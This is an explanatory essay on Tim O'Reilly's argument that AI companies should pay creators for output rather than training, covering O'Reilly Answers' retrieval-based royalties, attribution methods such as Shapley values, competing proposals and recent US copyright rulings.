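# Tim O'Reilly on "AI's original sin": copyright, attribution and paying creators

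## What is "AI's original sin", and how does O'Reilly propose to fix it?

"AI's original sin" refers to technology companies copying huge amounts of other people's writing, pictures and recordings, much of it under copyright, to build their AI systems without asking or paying. Michael Barbaro, who hosts The New York Times podcast *The Daily*, used the phrase in an April 2024 episode titled *A.I.'s Original Sin*. Two months later, the American publisher Tim O'Reilly borrowed it for the title of an essay. He proposed that AI companies track whose work goes into an answer and pay those people when the system produces it.

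O'Reilly is the founder and chief executive of O'Reilly Media, which sells technical books and training, mainly through an online subscription. According to *O'Reilly Media Names Julie Baron as Next President* (O'Reilly Media, 2026), the catalogue has more than 59,000 books and 5,000 courses, with nearly 200 live events a month. Part of each subscription goes to authors and publishers, usually based on how much subscribers use their work. O'Reilly also helped frame the terms "open source" and "Web 2.0", and he co-directs the AI Disclosures Project, a research group at the Social Science Research Council in New York. He has a financial interest in the remedy he recommends, because it would send money to companies like his, and it looks a good deal like the payment system his company already runs.

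### Copyright and the two stages of a language model

Copyright gives the creator of a work the exclusive right to publish it and profit from it. In the United States it applies automatically and generally lasts for the creator's life plus 70 years. It covers how an author expresses something, but anyone can use the facts and ideas. A chatbot can therefore repeat every fact in a news article without copying any of its sentences, and much of the dispute between publishers and AI companies comes from this.

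The main exception to copyright in American law is fair use, which allows some uses of a work without permission or payment. SUNY Oneonta's library guide, *fair use*, lists the four factors judges weigh: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the work's market or value. A use is more likely to qualify if it is "transformative", which Eastern Kentucky University's guide describes as adding something new, with a further purpose or a different character.

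Fair use comes up twice with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A court can ask whether the copying needed for training was fair, and separately whether a particular output infringes. During training, software feeds the model pieces of text from a very large collection, has it predict the next word, and slightly adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to improve the prediction. The process repeats billions of times. Afterwards the parameters stay fixed, and the model produces output by building a reply to someone's request word by word. On training, IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025) quotes the US Copyright Office's view that training on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative". O'Reilly had already been treating the two stages separately for some time.

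### The Altman call and "data dignity"

On 22 April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT, O'Reilly received an unexpected text message from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman wanted to discuss training the unreleased GPT-4 on O'Reilly books, and the two spoke a few days later. In *Copyright-Aware AI* (2025), O'Reilly recalls telling Altman that he could license the books only if OpenAI had a way to track their use and pay their authors, which he thought should be possible even with a language model. By his account, Altman found the idea very interesting and promised to get back to him, but never did. If O'Reilly's memory of this private conversation is accurate, he was willing from the start to let an AI company use the books, provided that payment was tied to use.

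Mike Loukides, the company's vice president of content strategy, and O'Reilly published their reasoning in *Copyright, AI, and Provenance* in December 2023. They started from "data dignity", an idea of Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft. The Ethical Tech Project's *Data Dignity* points to a 2018 article by Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, who wanted an online economy in which people are paid for the data they supply. Lanier's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down* describes an AI model as a new way for people to collaborate, rather than a new creature, because people made everything it draws on. On that view, it is natural to ask which people mattered to a given result. UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), a summary of a talk by Lanier, describes a calculation of provenance that would estimate the relative influence of specific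 inputs.

Loukides and O'Reilly took from Lanier's writing in *The New Yorker* the idea that training should be a protected activity but output can infringe copyright. They liked this distinction because people pay to buy books but not to learn from them. They also thought a good model benefits everyone, including the authors in its training data. Their example was a vague question about a novel in which two women drive to Parchman prison to collect a husband. The model named Jesmyn Ward's *Sing, Unburied, Sing*, and Ward may have sold a copy as a result.

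They went too far when they wrote that George R. R. Martin could search a model's parameters for the text of his novels and would not find it, because a model is in no sense a copy of its training data. By the following June, O'Reilly acknowledged that output can "closely resemble or duplicate elements of the training data". The correction does little to weaken his position, since he wants the rules to apply to output anyway.

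Tracing output to its sources was the harder problem. A model asked for some Shakespeare may begin with "To", which makes "be" more likely, which makes "or" more likely. The "or" is the next word in Hamlet's speech, but the model arrived at it through probabilities shaped by everything in the training data, and nobody can trace it back to one text. Loukides and O'Reilly concluded that training and output cannot be meaningfully distinguished in current models. That is loosely put, since training changes the model's parameters and generating output does not. Their example supports the narrower claim that a model working alone leaves no record of its sources.

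Their solution was retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds relevant documents and then gives them to the model to write from, leaving a record of what the model was given. They admitted that it would still be difficult to decide how much each document contributed, but they thought the record was enough to act on. They argued that authors should be paid "when the model produces their work as output", and that regulators should hold companies to this.

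They were less sure which outputs ought to count. A story in Ward's style, they thought, takes nothing from Ward and might even make the originals more valuable, as fan fiction does. But a currency-conversion program that a model reproduces from a programming book can replace what the author was selling. They then complicated this distinction with the 175 Nancy Drew novels, all written by ghostwriters under one invented name, because machines could well write the next ones. They were working toward a test of whether an output substitutes for the original, which is close to the fourth fair-use factor, the effect on the market.

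### Three problems and three guidelines

By June 2024, the New York Times had reported that OpenAI and Google transcribed YouTube videos to obtain more training text, and was itself suing OpenAI. A lawyer for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued that AI tools could exist only if developers trained on masses of data without licences, because the quantity was too great even for collective licensing. In *How to Fix "AI's Original Sin"*, O'Reilly rejected that choice between free data and no AI. He set aside the fine points of liability and asked the economic question of who should get what share of the value, and which institutions and business models would ensure that they got it.

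O'Reilly divided the problem into what developers take in as training data, what outputs they allow, and who profits from those outputs. Two disputes of the time had persuaded him that training was only part of the problem. Contributors to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions for free, were protesting against the use of their answers to train OpenAI's models. They had kept no economic rights in those answers, and O'Reilly thought they objected to losing credit much more than to the training itself. The Hollywood writers' strike had ended with a rule that studios may not count an AI draft as "source material" and then pay a writer the lower rate for adapting it. O'Reilly concluded that market power, as much as law, decides who profits from AI-made derivatives.

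His advice to developers came as three guidelines:

1. Train on copyrighted content that is freely available, but respect the signals by which owners restrict its use.
2. Produce outputs that respect what the developer can know about the source and its copyright.
3. Pay for the output, not the training.

O'Reilly is content for developers to train without a license on things like blog posts and YouTube plumbing tutorials. These are under copyright, but their makers posted them for anyone to see and hope mainly for attention. He wants developers to obey signals such as paywalls, terms of service, the "noindex" tag that tells search engines to leave a page out, and robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what automated visitors may not fetch. He thought opt-outs of this kind were fragile and poorly understood, and wanted training datasets to record each work's copyright status and what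 its owner wants done with it. In 2025 he defended training on public data more firmly, citing Google Books as clear precedent. The comparison is looser than he suggests, because Google scanned books to build an index that helps people find them, while a model that writes its own answers may keep people from looking for them.

O'Reilly's guideline on outputs extends what developers already do when they train chatbots to refuse requests for hate speech or dangerous instructions. He saw no reason why a system could not also take account of copyright. He was again concerned about outputs that substitute for the original work. A plot summary of *Dune* will not stop anyone writing novels, but a summary of a news article may be all that a reader wanted. He suggested that developers could compare their models' outputs with a shared collection of books labelled by copyright status.

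### Why payment should follow use

The guideline on payment sets O'Reilly apart from publishers who were signing licences with AI companies for large sums. He gave three reasons for not relying on such deals. Only the richest developers can afford to pay in advance for the best material, so licences shut out small companies and open-source projects. The fees are also probably too small to support a business or a profession over the long run: "Once you've licensed the chicken, the licensee gets the eggs." And the money often goes to intermediaries and never reaches the people who did the work.

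Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The worry about competition is reasonable, since a developer that pays per use owes little while it has few users. The worry about one-off fees applies to a single lump sum, but much less to a licence that is renewed every few years. Moving the payment from training to output does not remove intermediaries. A publisher can keep a royalty as easily as a licence fee, and how much the author receives depends on the author's contract with the publisher. O'Reilly's own company is an intermediary that pays contributors by use, which may be why he regards the problem as solvable.

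O'Reilly does not rule out licences altogether. In 2025, he described a future in which large models are trained on "all public content and licensed private content", which fits what he remembers telling Altman.

O'Reilly's scheme allows for arrangements other than a royalty on every answer. If owners prefer to sell their own work, the AI system should withhold it and point to where people can buy it. If a site depends on visitors, the developer should send it visitors or negotiate compensation for the loss. As a precedent for automating these arrangements, O'Reilly cited YouTube's Content ID, which matches music in uploaded videos to its owners and can direct advertising money to them. He recognized that text and songs from a model would be harder to match. If a model produces a song that sounds like Taylor Swift and software looks for the hundred most similar recordings, 99 might be poor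 imitations, which raises the question of whether the imitators should be paid. As one alternative, he suggested choosing the source beforehand. When someone wants a paragraph in the manner of Stephen King, the system would retrieve some representation of King's work and generate from that, and the user would pay King. Someone unwilling to pay would get generic horror. He conceded that this rested on naive assumptions about reaching millions of creators.

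### Why AI companies might want to pay

The guidelines rest on the claim that AI companies will eventually run short of material if they ruin their sources. The companies prize carefully written and edited work, and people produce less of it if they cannot make a living from it. O'Reilly compared this to the companies drying up the river they drink from. Copyright law does not cover facts, but in O'Reilly's view this does not protect the companies, because winning the right to summarise the news is worth little once nobody is reporting it. Search engines had also copied everything they could reach, but they sent readers back to the sites, and very few sites opted out.

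The 2024 essay gives no figures for a decline in new work, and O'Reilly still thought it too early for websites to panic or sue. *A Participatory Content-Aware Web* (2025), an account of a talk he gave for a consultation on copyright and AI at Oxford, mentions that the traffic *People*'s publisher gets from Google had fallen by about half in four years, though causes other than AI may have contributed. O'Reilly added that AI companies now need current material when they answer questions, as well as old material for training. A publisher who can cut off the supply of current material has some bargaining power.

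It is less clear than O'Reilly suggests that self-interest will then make the companies pay. New reporting is useful to every AI company that can read it, including those that paid nothing towards it, so each does best if the others pay. The account of the Oxford talk itself uses the phrase "tragedy of the commons", and solving one usually takes a rule or a way to exclude those who don't pay, because goodwill is seldom enough. The premise also fits some kinds of work better than others. As O'Reilly says, plenty of people write without expecting money, so the pressure would fall mostly on journalism, technical books and other work that is expensive to produce.

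### Many services instead of one

O'Reilly's preferred way to keep control with the owners is an "architecture of participation", an old idea of his. *The Architecture of Participation* (O'Reilly, 2004) uses the phrase to describe systems designed for user contribution, with Linux and the web as the main examples. Anyone can add a website without asking permission, because all websites follow the same protocols (the agreed rules by which computers exchange information), and people pursuing their own interests build something of common value as a by-product. His more recent definition, in a piece with the same title (O'Reilly, 2026), puts more emphasis on money. It describes a system with no central gatekeepers, where value circulates among participants instead of collecting at the centre.

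O'Reilly thinks the large AI developers are repeating the mistake of AOL and the original Microsoft Network, 1990s online services that tried to host everybody's content themselves. He proposes following the file permissions of the Unix operating system, which can open a file to everyone, to a group or only to its owner. Similarly, general AI models could train on whatever is free to read, while others could draw on the holdings of a company or community, or on one person's work. A chatbot would sometimes answer directly, sometimes refuse, and sometimes send the user to the New York Times's own chatbot. In the 2025 version, the general model responds with "let me ask O'Reilly", or Bloomberg, or *Nature*, and then returns a reply on terms set by the content's owner. O'Reilly suggested building this on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting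 models to outside tools and data.

The arrangement would often avoid the tracing problem, since an owner who answers the question already knows whose work went into the answer. But it would also need many mechanisms that nobody has built yet. In March 2026, O'Reilly listed some of them in *The Missing Mechanisms of the Agentic Economy*, including ways for AI systems to discover services, neutral rules for choosing among them, and a payment layer. He noted that several people had proposed charging for each call made through the Model Context Protocol, but none of the proposals had caught on.

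## How does O'Reilly Answers trace its sources and pay authors?

O'Reilly Answers is a question-answering tool inside O'Reilly Media's subscription platform. It writes replies from the platform's books, courses and videos, and links to the ones it used. The company then pays royalties to the people who made those sources. Brooker (2025), in *ChatGPT is 'ghost' of what publishers provide directly*, reported that a subscription cost $49 a month and that the platform had 2.5 million paying subscribers. O'Reilly Media built the tool with Miso Technologies, a small company that makes AI search engines for publishers. Miso's founders, Lucky Gunasekara and Andy Hsieh, came from a research lab at Cornell Tech in New York.

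### Why retrieval leaves a record

Answers relies on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the method that Loukides and O'Reilly recommended in 2023. In its basic form it has five steps:

1. Software splits every book into short passages and labels each with its place in the book.
2. A model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the passage. Passages close in meaning get similar numbers.
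3. When someone asks a question, the software computes an embedding for the question and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to it.
4. A language model receives the question together with those passages and writes an answer from them.
5. The answer cites the passages, and the software logs which ones they were.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a question about undoing a change in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). A passage on reversing mistakes has (0.6, 0.8), and a passage on choosing colours for charts has (−0.6, 0.8). One common measure of closeness multiplies the numbers in the same position and adds the results. For the passage on mistakes, that gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. For the passage on colours, it gives −0.48 + 0.48 =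 0. The software retrieves the passage on mistakes, even if it shares almost no words with the question.

The record of sources comes from the retrieval step, where each passage carries a label, so the company knows exactly what text the model received. A model that answers from its parameters alone retrieves nothing and leaves no such record, as in the Hamlet example. *Answers*, O'Reilly Media's article on the tool's design, gives this as a reason for not simply using a model like GPT or Gemini, since the company needed the record to calculate royalties.

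Retrieval also suits a publisher that adds thousands of items a year. A new book goes into the database and can appear in answers almost immediately, so its author can start earning from them. Adding the book to a model's parameters would take another round of slow and expensive training.

### From finding passages to writing answers

The first version of Answers, released in 2020, could not write its own answers. Miso built it on BERT, an open-source language model that is good at interpreting text but was not designed to write it. According to O'Reilly's *Don't get stuck. Get Answers*, Miso trained BERT further on tens of thousands of technical questions from web forums, and then on more than 3,300 O'Reilly books. The software split the books into sentences and recorded where each one appeared. It answered a question by taking the reader to the relevant passage and highlighting it. Payment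 was fairly simple at this stage because each answer was a passage from a particular book.

The version that O'Reilly Media released in June 2024 writes its own text using Llama 3, an open model from Meta. O'Reilly Media compares the system to an assembly line, in which several models each do one job. One finds candidate passages in the database, another ranks them, and a third checks that each is relevant. The system then trims text unrelated to the question, which makes errors less likely and saves money, since a model costs more to run on more text. Finally, a model writes the answer, keeping close to the experts' wording.

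Answers is supposed to decline a question if no source fits. Asked who won the World Series, it replies that it does not have enough information. The company presents this as a guard against made-up answers, but it also matters for royalties, because Llama 3 could probably name a winner from its parameters and the platform would have no author to pay for that answer.

A version of Answers for universities came out in July 2025, according to *O'Reilly Answers AI Tool* (Leventakou, 2025). Conference notes from September 2025, in One Man and His Blog's *O'Reilly Media* (2025), describe a forthcoming version 2.5 that would turn material into lists or step-by-step instructions, rewrite it for lay people and translate it. In the interface that Park (2025) shows students in *New AI Features in O'Reilly*, numbers beside the statements point to sources, and each source expands to show a summary of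 what the answer took from it. In July 2026 O'Reilly Media was still offering Answers, including inside Slack and Microsoft Teams. In October it launched a separate product, Expert Intelligence, which supplies passages from its catalogue to customers' own AI tools.

### Did the company train a model on its authors' books?

O'Reilly Media's statements conflict on whether Answers is a model trained on its authors' works. While the generative version was in development, the company's president, Laura Baldwin, wrote in *The O'Reilly approach to generative AI* that "we're training an LLM" (a large language model) solely on trusted content, including O'Reilly's own books and titles from nearly 200 partner publishers. In its 2024 account of Answers, the company denies that the tool is a massive language model trained on authors' works. Yet its press release for the same version (O'Reilly, 2024)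 describes answers as "trained solely on O'Reilly's catalog".

Part of the confusion probably comes from using "trained" to mean several things. Miso did train a model on O'Reilly books for the 2020 version, but to find useful passages rather than to write new ones. The press release seems to use "trained on" loosely, to mean that the answers draw on the catalogue. Baldwin's statement is harder to explain as loose wording, though the plan may have changed before the release. The 2024 denial makes sense if it refers to the model that writes the answers, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that no model behind Answers was ever trained on authors' books.

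Answers writes its responses with Llama, which Meta trained. Tim O'Reilly has pointed to reports that Meta used LibGen, a database of pirated books that contains virtually the whole O'Reilly catalogue. If those reports are right about Llama 3, Answers pays authors for the passages it retrieves but uses a model whose developer took the same authors' books without paying.

Baldwin also departed from the founder's rule of paying for the output, writing that all generative AI companies need to find a way to pay creators for works "used to train LLMs". Authors usually keep their copyright, but the company has the right to make derivative works from their content, and Baldwin promised only that authors would be aware of such plans. Partner publishers seem to have more control. At the conference Brooker covered, Julie Baron, then the company's chief product officer, said they have an "easy opt-in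 system".

### Where the royalties come from

O'Reilly pays royalties for answers out of subscription revenue and bases them on use, as it does with its other royalties, but use is harder to define for Answers. Someone who finds a solution in one paragraph may never open the rest of the book, so paying by pages or reading time would earn the author almost nothing for a passage that solved the whole problem. According to the notes in One Man and His Blog, organising the service around snippets meant creating a new royalty model.

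O'Reilly Media calls this model "revenue-neutral" and says it does not penalise contributors when Answers uses their material. "Revenue-neutral" could mean that an author earns as much from an answer as from the reading it replaces. It could also mean that the company pays out the same total whether or not people use Answers, in which case some authors could gain while others lose.

Suppose that $10 of a subscriber's monthly fee goes to royalties and that the subscriber does nothing all month except ask 100 questions. Each answer is worth 10 cents. If the subscriber asks 200 questions, each answer is worth 5 cents. Extra questions change how authors share the money but don't increase the total. Baron reported that Answers has led subscribers to open more titles, which helps authors whose books are older and more obscure. But if the total is fixed, their gain comes out of popular authors'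 royalties, unless Answers also attracts new subscribers or keeps existing ones from leaving.

### Dividing ten cents

Suppose that a million answers are worth 10 cents each and all cite the same three books: a Git handbook, a guide to the command line and a book on managing software teams. The company somehow estimates that the books contributed 23%, 42% and 35% of each answer. The handbook's contributors would then get $23,000, the guide's $42,000 and the management book's $35,000. Equal pay per citation would instead give each book's contributors about $33,333.

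Equal pay is easy to check, but a book cited for a passing remark earns as much as one that supplied the whole solution. Percentages seem fairer if they measure the right thing. The company could count the words in each retrieved passage, count the sentences that cite it, or measure how closely its embedding matches the question, and each method could produce a different split. Counting words, for example, could favor a long background passage over a single line from another book that solves the reader's problem.

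A more direct approach is to remove a source, generate the answer again and see how much worse it gets. This fails when sources overlap, as they often do in technical publishing, where dozens of books explain the same command. Suppose the handbook and the guide each contain everything needed for a 10-cent answer. Removing either one leaves the answer just as good, because the other is still there. Neither source would therefore earn anything under this test, although the answer needs at least one of them.

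The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing what a group produces together, handles this better. Imagine adding the sources one at a time and noting how much each raises the value of the answer when it arrives. A source's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the possible orders. For *n* sources, the share of source *i* is

φᵢ = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*)],

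where the sum runs over all *n*! orders, *P* is the set of sources that come before *i* in a given order, and *v* is the value of the answer that a set of sources makes possible.

The handbook and the guide can be added in either order. Whichever comes first adds 10 cents and the other adds nothing, so each book averages 5 cents. The table compares the rules for this case and two others, each with an answer worth 10 cents.

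| How the two books relate | Equal pay per citation | Removal test | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either book is enough alone | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
| The answer needs both books | 5 and 5 | 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 |
| One book has the whole answer, the other adds nothing | 5 and 5 | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 |

If a 10-cent answer needs both books, the removal test credits each book with the full 10 cents, for a total of 20 cents. Shapley values always add up to the value of the full answer, which is 10 cents here.

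But they are hard to calculate. The company would need to know what the answer is worth with every possible combination of sources. Three sources have 8 combinations, counting the one with no sources, and ten have 1,024. Somebody also has to put a price on each partial answer. The rule can also reward padding. If the publisher of the handbook brings out a second, nearly identical one, three books could then each answer the question alone. Each gets 3.33 cents, so the publisher's share rises from 5 cents to 6.67 without any new information. Equal pay per citation has the same weakness if the answer cites all three.

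Wang and colleagues have proposed a scheme based on Shapley values for compensating creators, which Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) cite in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*. O'Reilly Media has not said whether it uses anything similar.

### Does a citation show what the model used?

All of these rules assume that the company can tell which sources contributed to an answer. RAG only records which passages the model received. The model can also draw on its training, so it could write a sentence about Git from its parameters and cite a retrieved passage that happens to agree. The passage would support the sentence but might not have influenced it. A passage can also shape an answer that never cites it.

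Wührl and colleagues distinguish between sources in a model's training data and sources in the text it receives with a request. They count RAG among the designs that help with attribution, but call attribution as a whole "still largely unsolved". For training data, most available methods work backwards from a finished output, for example by looking for similar text or estimating the influence of individual training examples. They note that matching strings of words may identify the source of some facts, but not of features of style. They also doubt that one method could suit everyone, because people want attribution for different reasons. A writer hoping to become known as an expert needs to be named, while a blanket licence might satisfy someone who mainly wants to be paid.

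Sources are easier to trace in Answers than in a general chatbot because it searches a closed collection and its models are supposed to write only from what they retrieve. Its citations can still mislead. Rutgers University Libraries, in *Generative AI Features in Major Databases & Platforms*, tell users to check that the tool interpreted the cited sources accurately.

An imperfect record may not matter much for royalties. O'Reilly Media has long paid authors when subscribers use their books, without trying to establish what anybody learned from them. It could reasonably treat answers the same way and pay for the passages that the system selected and showed to the reader. Verifying that the system consulted a passage is easier than verifying that the passage caused the answer. But the company makes a stronger claim, that its data shows "the contribution of every referenced author's work in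 an answer", which a list of retrieved passages cannot establish by itself.

### What the company has disclosed

O'Reilly Media has explained where the royalties come from and, in outline, how the software identifies sources. When announcing the 2024 version, the company mentioned an algorithm that attributes the content behind each answer so that it can allocate a royalty. Its published accounts of Answers do not include the formula, the value of an answer, the split between author and publisher, or the total paid so far. So outsiders cannot tell whether the system uses equal shares, percentages or something more complex, or whether an author whose book appears in thousands of answers earns a meaningful amount.

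Authors could fill some of this gap, but none seems to have published figures for royalties from Answers. The public figures are for other payments. In *Hey AI, Can You Just Give Me a Hat Tip Please?*, published on O'Reilly Media's own site, Andrew Stellman (2026) expects a cheque for around $9,000 from Anthropic and says his longtime co-author, Jenny Greene, should get about the same.

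## Should creators be paid for training, for output, or not at all?

O'Reilly thinks AI companies should pay creators for output but not for training. Some writers and legal scholars want the companies to ask permission and pay before they train, while others think the companies owe creators nothing. The economist Joshua Gans would let companies train freely but make them compensate creators who can prove large losses.

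### Permission and payment before training

The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, is suing OpenAI alongside The New York Times and others. Pasquale and Sun (2024) argue for the writers' side in *Consent and Compensation*. They warn that cheap AI content could push the value of creative work below what creators need to live on, and say that technology companies built this competition from creators' own works without their consent.

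Loukides and O'Reilly argued that people pay to buy books but not to learn from them. Tech Policy Press' *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need Learnright* answers that copyright law left learning free when all the learners were human, and no human could memorize thousands of artists' work and instantly produce variations on it. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* therefore proposes a "learnright", a new exclusive right to license works for AI training, in addition to authors' existing rights.

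A right like this would let authors refuse, whereas O'Reilly would let developers train on anything freely available unless its owner has signalled otherwise. The right would also cover harm that his scheme misses. Suppose a model learns from thousands of romance novels, and readers then switch to new ones written by AI. If no output reproduces a particular novel, none of the novelists would be paid under O'Reilly's scheme.

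He would probably reply that training licences favour rich developers and pay too little, as he argued in 2024. He already distrusted cheap licences around 2000, when a startup called Books24x7 offered to license his company's books for what he describes as pennies per book per customer, which the company would have had to share with its authors. He turned the offer down and invited his biggest competitors to join a shared platform instead. That experience is a reason to refuse a low price, but a training licence could also charge more, or charge by use.

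### No payment at all

Kevin Kelly (2026), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *Arguments in Favor of AI Fair Use* that society should treat training as fair use. He says training turns human expression into a "latent space", an abstract map of how everything in the training data relates. In his view, the map contains no expression, and nobody can turn it back into the original works. He adds that people use it for tasks unlike reading, such as troubleshooting a broken device. He compares the copies made during training to the temporary copy a phone makes of a web page.

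Kelly's best argument against payment is that each work contributes little. He thinks 99% of almost every source is redundant, so removing an average one would make virtually no difference to a model. Much of what a model can generate about *Star Wars* may come from reviews by people who watched the films. He also says nobody can calculate how much a particular source influenced a model with trillions of parameters.

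Loukides and O'Reilly made a similar point about tracing with their Hamlet example. But the argument from redundancy has the same flaw as the removal test for royalties. A model may not need any particular Git handbook, but it can't answer questions about Git if its training data contains nothing about it.

Kelly is still probably right that most shares would be tiny. If a developer set aside $100 million a year for the makers of 100 million works, the average payment would be a dollar per work each year. This supports O'Reilly's case for paying when a system retrieves a work, because then only a few sources share the money for each answer.

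Kelly also compares a model to a student who learns from a borrowed library book. O'Reilly had already rejected this comparison when OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, made it. Lehane said the methods of DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, were more like putting a new cover on a library book and selling it. O'Reilly replied that ChatGPT also produces substitutes for the works it learned from.

Kelly and O'Reilly also disagree about incentives. Kelly points out that American copyright exists to encourage creation for the public's benefit, not necessarily to protect anyone's income, and says that nearly every day people send him things they made with AI. O'Reilly describes his business as finding gaps in what people know and paying experts to fill them. Both could be right, because AI may lead to a lot more casual creation while making it harder to fund a technical book that takes an expert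 a year to write.

### Can a model contain a copy of a book?

Kelly's claim that training only goes one way resembles Loukides and O'Reilly's 2023 claim that a model isn't a copy of its training data "in whole or in part, lossy or lossless". They cited an early lawsuit in which the judge called it "nonsensical" to claim that a model itself infringed the authors' copyrights.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested how much of several books they could get out of four commercial models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%.

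Loukides and O'Reilly were right that nobody will find a novel's sentences by reading through a model's parameters, but that matters much less if the model can write out nearly the whole novel. Kelly suggests that a model may pick up verbatim quotations from secondary sources, which could explain how it reproduces a famous line but hardly an entire book. *Harry Potter* is an extreme example, though, because so many copies and excerpts circulate online. Most technical books are probably much harder to extract.

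The finding is a bigger problem for O'Reilly's description of models than for his payment scheme. Nobody can say which text led a model to write the word "or", but software can easily match a thousand consecutive words to the book they came from. Verbatim copying is therefore the easiest kind of output to charge for, even if the model leaves no record of its sources, while paraphrases are much harder to charge for.

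### Paying for proven losses

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, published "Permission to Learn" in the *Network Law Review* on 28 October 2026. According to Brinsa's *Involuntary Credit* (2026), Gans would let AI companies train on whatever they want, with no opt-out for creators. Creators whose losses passed a threshold could then claim lost profits, meaning what they would have earned if the AI had never existed minus what they actually earned.

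Several of Gans's books were in Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated titles, but he says he can't tell from this how much they helped any model or whether he lost sales. In *How should we deal with copyright and AI?*, he also notes that a model can produce a near copy of something without having trained on it directly. Both points are reasons to look at the harm to creators instead of the contents of the training data.

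Gans (2026) sets out the economic theory in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. He assumes that AI companies can't negotiate with every creator because they need too many works and each negotiation costs money. Full copyright would then keep useful material out of training, and no copyright would leave creators unprotected. He shows that settling the matter after training can be better for society than either option.

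Brinsa mainly objects that the theory ignores the cost of proving a loss, because it assumes that everyone can see the harm once the model launches. Suppose the threshold is $10,000, and a novelist who would have earned $50,000 earns $38,000. The $12,000 loss is above the threshold, so the novelist can claim all of it. But if an expert charges $15,000 to show that AI was responsible, the claim isn't worth making. Gans concedes that smaller creators "may struggle to obtain what they are owed".

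There is also a political problem, because a court could declare training fair use but only Congress could create the new right to compensation. Brinsa warns that creators could lose the claim over training and never get the compensation. Gans has filed a brief in the litigation against OpenAI, and OpenAI has included it among excerpts from 20 filings that support fair use.

O'Reilly would probably say that a record of use makes most of this unnecessary, since nobody has to prove a loss to collect a royalty. But his scheme and Gans's would pay different people, as these three cases show.

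| Creator | Licence for training | No payment | Gans's compensation | O'Reilly's payment for output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a manual in the training data that no answer uses | Fee | Nothing | Nothing, unless sales fall | Nothing |
| Novelist who loses readers to AI novels that copy nothing | Fee | Nothing | Lost profits, if above the threshold | Probably nothing |
| Author of a handbook that still sells well and appears in many answers | Fee | Nothing | Nothing | Royalty |

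O'Reilly's scheme would pay creators when their work is useful, while Gans's would compensate them for harm. Novelists are the hardest case for O'Reilly because he worries about outputs that substitute for the original, yet a new AI novel could replace an author's work in the market without drawing on it in any way a royalty system could trace.

### What American courts have decided

Loukides and O'Reilly also wrote in 2023 that pointing out AI companies' use of pirated books made "good press" but had no legal value, because copyright law doesn't govern how someone acquires a text. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled otherwise in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit brought by authors. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) explains that he considered the training separately from Anthropic's storage of pirated copies in a central library. He found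 that the training was fair use but the pirated library was not. How a text is acquired matters because downloading a pirated book makes a copy of it, and copyright restricts copying.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026. It compensates authors and publishers for pirated copies, the complaint that Loukides and O'Reilly had dismissed. It has little to do with training licences or royalties on output, and it doesn't bind other courts.

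Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour, mainly because the authors had not produced good evidence of harm to their market. Lee (2025), in testimony to the Senate, agreed with both judges that training has a highly transformative purpose. But the judges disagreed about market harm. Chhabria thought AI could flood the market with competing works, which Mass Law Blog calls a new theory of "market dilution". Under this theory, training can harm authors even if the model never repeats their sentences. Alsup had rejected a similar argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create too many competing writers.

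The first American appeals court to consider AI training ruled for the copyright owner. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, the Third Circuit ruled on 29 September 2026 against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used material derived from Westlaw's headnotes to build a legal search tool. The ruling covered 2,243 headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judge's decision. In *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, Brinsa (2026) emphasizes that Ross had trained its system to compete with Westlaw.

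Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks the reasoning is bad news for companies like OpenAI. Madigan was writing for the Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for copyright owners. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect the reasoning to come up in other lawsuits very soon.

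These cases partly support O'Reilly. He has always cared about substitution, and Ross lost after building a substitute. But the cases make it harder to separate training from output as he does. If a product competes with the works used to build it, a court can count that against the training itself. O'Reilly also overstates the law when he writes that generating derivative works that compete with the original is "definitely not fair use". Judges weigh competition alongside the other fair use factors, and Meta won despite Chhabria's worries about the market.

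The federal government has sided with the AI companies. In a statement filed on 1 September 2026 in the litigation against OpenAI, the Department of Justice described training as extraordinarily transformative, according to *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security* (2026). The department also warned that restricting training material could slow scientific progress and weaken the economy. AI companies already faced 87 copyright lawsuits in the United States by March. The courts had still not settled whether companies may train on copyrighted work when Williams reviewed the cases on 5 November in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

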